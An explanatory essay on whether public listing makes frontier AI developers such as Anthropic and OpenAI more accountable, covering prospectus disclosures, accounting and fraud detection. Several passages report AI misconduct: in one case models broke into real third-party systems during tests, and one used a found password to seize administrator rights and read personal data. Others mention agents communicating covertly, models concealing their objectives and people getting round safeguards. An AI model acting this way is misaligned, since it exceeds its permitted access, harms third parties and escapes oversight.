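# Whether public listing would make frontier AI developers more or less accountable

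## What does accountability mean for an AI developer, and what does a listing change?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A public listing puts a company's shares on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy and sell them. For years the only frontier developers on US exchanges were Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Microsoft, which had all listed long before they built such models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June 2026 after merging with his AI company xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed that November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed the first papers for its own listing.

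A company that lists its shares takes on legal duties, comes under outside scrutiny and opens its ownership to a very large number of potential investors. It also acquires a share price that its managers have reason to defend. People who follow AI disagree about which of these changes matter more, partly because they use the word "accountable" differently.

### Information, questioning, consequences

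People mostly use "accountability" as a term of praise. Bovens wanted a definition that could be checked, so his 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and doubt the answers, then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps the same steps.

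People tend to leave out the last step, the possibility of consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They can be informal, such as public disgrace, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody, for example, can still expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. If a bad answer can have no consequences at all, Bovens counts the exchange only as providing information.

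By this standard, a developer that posts a safety report on its website has not yet accounted to anyone. Transparency is necessary, because a forum needs facts to question the company, but no particular forum has to read the report, and the company need not reply to those who do. Consulting the public before releasing a model also falls short, because it gathers opinions for a decision, while accountability requires someone to judge what the company did afterwards. A company can also impose the duty on itself. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Whether that amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense depends on what happens to Anthropic when the evaluators object to what they find.

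### Accountable to whom?

An AI developer has at least three audiences of this kind, and they want different things.

Investors have put in money. They can question managers, and if the answers are poor they can vote against the directors, sue, or sell.

The state acts through regulators, courts and legislators. It can impose the heaviest consequences because it can order a company to stop, whether or not the company is listed. In June 2026, when Anthropic was still private, the US government ordered it to suspend its new Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns, according to *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026).

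The people affected by the systems include users, workers whose jobs change, and the owners of computers that an AI agent breaks into. They are the largest group and the worst equipped to hold developers accountable. They can sometimes go to court and can always complain to the press, but they mostly depend on the state to question developers for them.

Calling a developer "more accountable" means little without saying to whom, because greater accountability to one group can harm another. Suppose a developer halts work on a model for six months because a test went badly. People outside the company may be safer for it, but shareholders bear the cost, and shareholders with strong control over the company might have prevented the halt. Or suppose the developer discovers a weakness in software that banks use. The government may want it kept secret until someone has fixed it, while investors may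 want to know at once.

### What changes on the day of a listing

The founders, employees and investment funds that own a private company trade their shares by private arrangement and receive whatever information they negotiated. A listed company has to publish accounts at regular intervals, and anyone can look up its share price. Manx Radio's *Anthropic becomes latest AI company to go public* pointed out that outsiders would learn for the first time whether Anthropic made a profit.

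An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company can sell new shares and keep the money, and existing shareholders can sell some of theirs too. After that, investors mostly trade with one another, and the company earns nothing from those trades.

Before selling shares to the public, a company in the United States files a prospectus on Form S-1, which sets out its accounts, risks and governance. It may first submit a confidential draft. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one, which gave it "the option to go public" once the regulator had finished its review.

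The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share markets, looks at whether a company has told investors everything material, meaning whatever a reasonable investor would weigh in deciding to buy, sell or vote. It does not certify that the share price is fair or that the product is safe. A company could therefore satisfy the SEC with a prospectus that candidly describes a dangerous model.

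A company can divide its shares into classes with different voting and economic rights, which lets founders keep control even after selling most of the company. Public investors' voting power therefore depends on which class they can buy.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations. Such a company still pursues profit, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose in its charter and the interests of the people it affects, who gain no vote under this legal form.

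Judged by Bovens's steps, a listing mainly strengthens a developer's accountability to investors. They get regular information, occasions to question managers and several ways to punish a bad answer. The state gains a second way to monitor the developer, through the SEC, but only on a narrow subject. The people affected by the systems can read the same documents as everyone else. This transparency is useful, but it gives them no power to question or punish the developer unless they buy shares or persuade someone else to act.

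### Where the developers stand in December 2026

Microsoft has been publicly traded since 1986, Google (now Alphabet) since 2004 and Facebook (now Meta) since 2012. AI is one of several businesses at each company, so news about advertising or cloud computing can easily obscure how investors react to one model's conduct.

The same is true of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, a company that also launches rockets. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $135 and closed about 19% higher on 12 June, their first day of trading. Ma puts the sale at $85 billion. The difference may come from the banks' option to buy up to 15% more shares, which usually raises about that much.

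Anthropic broke the record five months later, when it offered 980 million shares at $83 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion and that all but about 24 million of the shares came from the company itself. The banks then exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, worth about $12 billion at the offer price. The original offering covered only about a twentieth of the company, which was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

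ABC News called Anthropic the first major AI lab to reach an IPO, which is true only if one excludes xAI, as part of a rocket company, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. Both were trading there by July, when *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) described investors bracing for the end of the period in which early holders may not sell. They were still trading on 27 November, when *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%*, in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026), reported that each had risen more than 18% at one point that day. MiniMax trades as MINIMAX-W because the Hong Kong exchange adds a W to the names of companies whose share classes carry unequal votes.

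OpenAI remains private. It announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially with the SEC, but it has not set a price or a date. According to the latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), published on 1 December, the company expects to list in the first half of 2027.

The need for money explains most of this timing. In April, Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) noted that neither company had to list immediately, since private investors, including Middle Eastern state funds, were still willing to invest, but that the supply of private money was "not bottomless". Ortutay reported that by November Anthropic had committed to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years. Few private funding rounds could cover much of that.

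### The case that a listing makes a developer answer for more

Marta Khomyn, who teaches finance at Adelaide University, made this case in Asia Times just before SpaceX listed. Her argument relies on investor lawsuits. A listed developer has to disclose more about its risks than a private one, and if it misleads investors they can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. Investor suits can lead to large settlements, such as the $2.43 billion Bank of America paid over its purchase of Merrill Lynch. Khomyn imagines Anthropic leaking the code of its Mythos model and North Korean hackers using it against US government systems. The share price falls, investors sue over the undisclosed risk, and every other developer has a reason to be more careful and more candid. Index funds and pension funds would also give hundreds of millions of people a financial interest in how developers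 behave. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made a milder version of the point in an April interview quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). She called listing a "credentializing moment" because from then on people check the company's balance sheet and the SEC governs it.

Investors could sue in fewer cases than Khomyn's example suggests. The US Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that Rule 10b-5 covers false statements and half-truths but not pure silence, so investors would have to identify a statement by Anthropic that the leak showed to be misleading. Khomyn concedes a more fundamental limit, which is that the law primarily protects investors and protects everyone else only indirectly, when the harm affects the share price. Slow and diffuse harms, which many people fear most from AI, may never affect a quarter's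 earnings.

### The case that it makes a developer answer to the wrong people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* on 11 September 2026 that a listing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". According to Ma's report of the interview, his reasons were that AI agents had recently hacked websites and communicated with one another covertly, and that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability. A pause would cost money, and Altman said OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure, in which a nonprofit controls the business, for moments like this one, because it had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". On this view, a listing would bring in new owners who would press for growth just when a developer ought to slow down, so making the developer more accountable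 to them would make it serve everyone else worse.

This is a serious argument, but it supports less than it seems to. OpenAI already has shareholders who expect a return. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors have put in more than $180 billion. Freedom from shareholders also gives managers more discretion, which makes them accountable to the public only if some other forum can question how they use it. At OpenAI that job falls chiefly to the nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors.

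### What OpenAI has said about the trade-off

Altman has never sounded keen on running a public company. In a December 2025 podcast that Rogelberg quotes, he said he was "0%" excited to run one and that OpenAI being public might be "really annoying". But he also called it "cool" that public markets get to take part in creating value, and said that OpenAI needed a lot of capital and would at some point cross "all of the shareholder limits". He was probably referring to the US rule that requires a private company to report much as a listed one does once it has too many shareholders, generally 2,000 holders of record. If so, OpenAI would eventually have had to disclose its accounts even if it had stayed private.

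In its statement on filing in June 2026, carried by ABC News, the company called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and said that some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". Two days later, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported Altman's message to employees. In August, Friar told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

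The listing date was already known when Altman gave safety as the reason for it. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) traces the date to June, when Altman reportedly refused to list sooner at a lower valuation because he wanted $1 trillion. Stan counts three explanations for the date (valuation, readiness and safety) and allows that all of them can be true. Because the company had other reasons to delay, the delay is weak evidence that safety decided the matter.

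Altman also said in September that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. That month the company was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes reported that by 1 December OpenAI had cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, and that it had not yet completed the smaller round.

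## What does a listing make a developer reveal?

Until Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, outsiders pieced its finances together from company announcements and leaked documents. They most often saw annualized revenue, or "run rate", which projects the sales of a short recent period over a year. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion in May. In August, Fortune also published figures from investor documents, which put revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and mentioned an adjusted operating profit in the second. Anthropic declined to comment. In its June notice about the confidential draft, Anthropic had said little more than that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

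Some of the rest came from other companies' filings. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traced Amazon's investments in Anthropic to Amazon's own quarterly reports, and CNBC used SpaceX's prospectus to report on Anthropic's computing, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Your AI Reference also put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $10 billion, but the accounts later showed $4.6 billion. The writer had probably mistaken the year-end run rate for the year's revenue.

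### What the accounts added

*Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, describes a 338-page prospectus that shows annual revenue rising from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. The figures in the first version stopped at the end of June, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought 26 days was too short to prepare accounts to the standard of a prospectus and expected the third-quarter figures in the next amendment. That amendment included them on 2 November, and Rijo (2026) reviewed them in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

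| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | profit of $0.97 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | loss of $0.57 billion |

The first row is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Anthropic attributed the return to a loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

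None of the figures in the table had been audited. The SEC requires three years of audited annual accounts from a company of Anthropic's size, so its accounts are audited for 2023 to 2025 but not for 2026. Because Anthropic sold about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, investors had to value it largely on unaudited numbers. The customer counts are also Anthropic's own measures. Investors can still sue over a false figure, whether or not an auditor has checked it.

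The prospectus mostly confirmed the leaked revenue figures. First-quarter revenue matched the investor documents, and second-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to $46 billion, close to the run rate reported in May. The earlier reports gave the wrong impression of profit. Mowshowitz quotes a Bloomberg report that put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion. The amendment showed a loss of $567 million. A company chooses what to leave out of an adjusted figure. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the second-quarter profit that Anthropic described to investors left out the cost of paying staff in shares. In an SEC filing, a company that gives an adjusted figure must show the standard one at least as prominently and explain the difference.

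Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure is a poor guide to how its business performed. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing notes and similar instruments that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

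Anthropic's most newsworthy disclosure was the size of its commitments to buy computing. Reporters already knew they ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the first version of the prospectus left the total blank. On 2 November Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the 2 November version with the next one, of 10 November, and found the total had risen to $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion of this falls within the twelve months after 30 September and about $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Termination rights or unmet conditions apply to $186.2 billion.

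Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, so Anthropic has committed to spend more on computing over the coming year than it would take in if sales stopped growing. It has plenty of cash to cover a gap, but the comparison shows how heavily the company depends on growth. Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison in September.

The filings also showed how closely Anthropic's suppliers, owners and customers overlap. In the 10 November version, Anthropic disclosed that Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies would buy $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the IPO. Several of them sell it chips or computing. Sacra notes that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, though none exceeded 10%. Before any of these filings, Jia, a law student, correctly predicted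 in *The LLM Public Offering* that a prospectus would reveal that suppliers were also investors.

### OpenAI's $20 billion

OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, so the public still depends on leaks for its figures. In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion, but on 8 October Mills, also at Axios, reported that it was $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* cites a *Financial Times* report that the lower figure came from documents OpenAI had shared with its backers.

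The gap comes from two ways of counting a developer's sales through a partner. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use the developer's model. The cloud company keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer, which spends $50 running the model.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut, as an expense | $20 | none |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
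| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

The developer ends up with the same $30 either way, but the developer looks a quarter larger under the gross method and more profitable per dollar of sales under the net method. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that which method applies depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic counts such sales gross, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Both comply with US accounting rules.

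According to Mills's sources, investors wanted an OpenAI figure comparable with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion was OpenAI's revenue calculated by Anthropic's method. If that is right, the missing $20 billion is money that customers pay and OpenAI's partners keep. The figure was defensible for that comparison but became misleading once it reached the press without its label.

A published prospectus would have explained how each company counted revenue, because companies have to describe their method there. The two companies' figures still would not have been comparable at a glance, since both methods are lawful. A prospectus can also include annualized revenue, as Anthropic's does in a line for "Run-Rate Revenue".

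OpenAI has audited accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts how OpenAI's 2025 statement became public through the writer Ed Zitron and was verified by the *Financial Times*. It showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. A private company can commission the same audit as a listed one but choose who sees it. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, describes listed AI companies' shares falling on the October news. Investors in those companies lost money over a correction to accounts they had never been entitled to see.

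### One safety fact, followed through the filings

Securities law handles financial matters best. A paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus on how fast AI is speeding up its own research is a better test of what a listing reveals about safety. If each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to test models and notice that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic set a threshold for automated research in its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to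 bring further acceleration. Anthropic can meet this test by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

The company had been close to a twofold speedup for months. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it "plausible" that it had exceeded two overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

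In the prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three days later and drew on unusual access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable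 analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR could show little of its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

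On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the accompanying safety document that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. On 10 November it filed its second amendment, in which it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. The two documents are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's direction. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. To learn that Anthropic had crossed one of its own main warning thresholds, people had to read a share-sale document, and preferably compare it with the previous version.

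The two versions were hard to compare. 梁 points out that Anthropic had also replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in much of the 10 November text, following a presidential order that applies to federal agencies and does not bind the company. A mechanical comparison would make the changed safety paragraph hard to find among the swapped words.

### What securities law contributed

Most of this story has nothing to do with securities law. Anthropic wrote the threshold into its policy, committed there to publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, and gave METR access, none of which SEC rules require. The reviews also began well before the public filing. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, citing among other things a staff survey that was too weak to be much evidence about risk.

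Securities law required Anthropic to keep its paragraph true, because a prospectus has to be accurate when the company sells the shares. Once Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold, saying that it "may imminently" do so would have been a half-truth, and investors could have sued over it. Without the offering, Anthropic could have waited until its next risk report to disclose that it met the threshold.

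The dates don't show whether Anthropic would have made the decision in November without an IPO. The new model or METR's assessment could equally have prompted it, and Anthropic had already promised in the Mythos 5.2 document to publish more on acceleration soon. The news would probably have come out in some form. Better evidence may come from the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic, which the SEC publishes at least 20 business days after it finishes reviewing the prospectus, so mid-December at the earliest. The letters will show any questions the SEC's staff raised about the paragraph.

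A company about to sell shares also has a selfish reason to be frank, because buyers who knew the bad news beforehand cannot easily claim later that the company misled them. That reason is strongest before the sale, so Anthropic's prospectus may be the most candid document it ever files. A listed company has to update its risk warnings in quarterly reports when they change materially. The SEC also requires a notice within four business days for certain sudden events, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or a material cyberattack on the company, but crossing an AI safety threshold is not one of them.

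Neither METR nor the filing gave the public the evidence. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Zinner observes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Anthropic is legally answerable for the conclusion it gave investors, but they have almost nothing to check it against.

### What matters to an investor

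Beyond the items on the SEC's form, a company has to disclose only the material facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Jia notes that the SEC has no disclosure rules written for the risks of modern AI, but hoped that filings would still explain what developers optimize their models for and which commercial incentives they build into training. The materiality standard covers such information only if it matters to investors.

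Investors may read the announcement that Anthropic has met the acceleration threshold differently from everyone else. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A shareholder could therefore see meeting the threshold as good news about future products. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing with the announcement, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the shares sold at $83. Demand had many causes, but the disclosure did not deter buyers.

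Some safety facts would hardly interest an investor. According to an item on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that models' written-out reasoning had accidentally been included in the calculation of training rewards, in at least 2.7% of episodes for two of its models. Safety researchers care about this because they read a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring thoughts, and researchers would lose one of their few ways to detect those intentions. The error probably won't affect next quarter's sales. Anthropic published it under its own policy, and a developer without such a policy could have left it undisclosed without misleading shareholders.

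A developer's prospectus also needs to contain less about its models when the developer is combined with more businesses. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is only one of SpaceX's products, so a failure that harmed many Grok users could be too small to be material for SpaceX, while the same failure in Claude would affect almost everything Anthropic sells. Accounting rules partly correct for this by making a company report the revenue and profit of each of its large businesses separately, but no SEC rule requires a separate safety record for each. SpaceX could therefore satisfy the law with a much less detailed account of Grok in its prospectus than Anthropic had to give of Claude.

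### Ninety pages of warnings

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page S-1. Some of these risks have probably never appeared in a prospectus. Anthropic warned that it could lose sight of what happens inside the company as Claude does more of the work, that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

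A warning does not oblige the company to do anything about the danger. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic conceding that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. An investor who reads this has no right to better safeguards, and has a weaker claim if they fail. Anthropic's plans for what happens beyond the threshold come from its safety policy rather than the filing. Zinner describes one plan to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but says in the policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

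A warning protects the company that gives it, so lawyers have good reason to add more. The SEC tries to limit this by discouraging companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and by requiring a short summary when the risk section runs past 15 pages. Anthropic's section was six times that length. Mowshowitz called prospectuses mostly "repetitious boilerplate" that no one will read, though he maintained that the important parts still matter.

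Mowshowitz also complains, more seriously, that Anthropic plays down the danger. Two days after the first version appeared, he wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of keeping AI's goals in line with people's as a fairly ordinary one, and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

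The wording of the central passage supports his point. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company reports the concern without quite saying that it shares it. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which a reader would not guess from Anthropic's wording.

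There are two decent replies. The first is that a prospectus describes risks to an investment, and human extinction is a poor fit because there would be no investment left to value. Lawyers will also hesitate to let a company state as fact something on which experts disagree so widely. The second is that Anthropic was much blunter about nearer dangers, and became blunter still after Mowshowitz wrote. 梁 found that in the 10 November version, Anthropic moved the risk of models misbehaving to the top of the list and added real incidents. During outside cybersecurity tests, a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models broke into real third-party systems. One of them, unable to abandon an impossible task, used a password it had found to take administrator rights, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that its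 investigation had found no model coordinating with others or trying to evade oversight.

Here too, the law affected how the disclosure was worded more than which facts became public. US courts have allowed suits against companies that described something as a possibility when it had already happened, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to change "may" to "did". The public had apparently already heard about the incidents, since ABC News' article of 27 October links to an earlier story about Anthropic's models hacking three organizations during tests.

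Judging by the later version, Mowshowitz's charge is right about extinction but too harsh about misbehaving models. His point about the cost of safety is harder to answer, because a list of dangers doesn't show investors how much revenue Anthropic would give up to avoid them. Investors also cannot treat the SEC's review as a guarantee. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

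## Who checks what a listed developer says?

No regulator vouches for Anthropic's prospectus, so other people largely have to check whether a listed developer is telling the truth. Auditors and analysts read its accounts, and employees and reporters may come across evidence that it is not. Some traders also have a reason to look for problems because they make money when the share price falls. Most of these people have no legal duty to look for fraud.

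### Who finds corporate fraud

The best evidence on who uncovers corporate fraud comes from older scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, including Enron and WorldCom, came to light. They started from 2,171 class actions filed between 1996 and 2004. In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares over some period. They kept US companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light, which was often not the person who became famous for it. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower.

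Some companies revealed their own misconduct, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases. The analysts' share is the published totals minus the other groups' shares. About 5% of cases had some other source.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Do they watch private companies too? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Yes |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Hardly, because they need shares to borrow |
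| Analysts | about 14% | A few |
| Journalists | 13% | Yes |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Yes |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Yes, if the company commissions an audit |
| The SEC | 7% | Yes, when private shares change hands |
| Shareholders | 3% | Yes, with whatever information they negotiated |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% | Seldom |

Weighting cases by fines and settlements raised journalists' share to 24%, presumably because a big scandal makes a better story. The other groups' shares barely changed.

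Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people already know and what they stand to gain. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while lawyers and SEC officials have to look for it. Inside access raised someone's chance of being the one to expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, and a direct financial reward raised it by 23 points.

Employees, journalists and industry regulators made 43% of the discoveries, and all of them can watch an unlisted company too. A listing mainly adds short sellers and analysts, who made a little over a quarter. The comparison is rough because every company in the sample was publicly traded, and reporters can more easily investigate a company that publishes its accounts.

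### How much nobody finds

A study of exposed frauds can't count the ones that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and reporters and short sellers searched their accounts for similar fraud.

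The researchers counted only frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. For example, if fraud then came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, and the two groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. The share would be lower if some fraud at Andersen's former clients still went undetected.

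The real figures were close to that. The researchers put the chance of detection between 29% and 52%, depending on how they defined misconduct, with a best estimate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They divided the observed rate of fraud by the chance of detection and estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%). A larger share, 41%, misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical errors.

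The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Earlier studies found that, despite the firm's reputation, these clients corrected their accounts no more often than similar companies did. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the cases settled before any court could rule on intent.

The data are two decades old, and later rules may have made fraud easier to detect. But Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that companies start more frauds in booms, when people monitor them less and managers gain more from cheating. The market now looks much like a boom, with two record-breaking IPOs within five months.

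Both studies rely mainly on cases that hurt investors, so neither measures how often companies mislead people about safety. If a developer had lied about a safety test and its share price hadn't moved, the lie would probably not have led to a lawsuit or appeared in the data. The detection rate for such lies could be well below a third.

### Auditors

An auditor sees more than almost any other outsider, because the company opens its internal records so the auditor can test the accounts. An auditor who finds a problem can qualify its opinion or resign, and investors treat either as a serious warning. But the company pays the auditor, and the auditor's job is narrower than many investors think. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who described an audit as an attestation of the accounts "based on information that the company itself provides".

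Auditors who expose a client's fraud also risk losing business. Half of them lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else. The normal rate for large companies was 5%.

Rules can lead auditors to expose more fraud. In October 2002 a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting it, and the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% before the Enron and WorldCom scandals to 24% afterwards. Auditors were also under intense public pressure in those years, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

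An AI developer's auditors can check whether it counts revenue by the method it describes and whether it totals its computing commitments correctly. They consider a dangerous model only if it affects the accounts, for example because the company expects to pay damages. OpenAI already commissions audits as a private company, which limits how much listing would change.

### The SEC's staff

The SEC's staff can question a company about its prospectus, delay the sale of shares, and investigate afterwards. The agency's anti-fraud rules also cover private share sales, so the agency can already pursue a developer that lies to a venture fund. A listing gives the staff regular filings to read and many more investors to protect.

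The SEC has never had the money to pursue every case. From 2001 to 2014 it published an average of 54 enforcement releases a year on accounting and auditing, while investors filed about 220 class actions, according to figures that Dyck and colleagues cite. Political pressure doesn't necessarily slow a listing. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the SEC to delay SpaceX's offering because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*, but SpaceX still listed in June.

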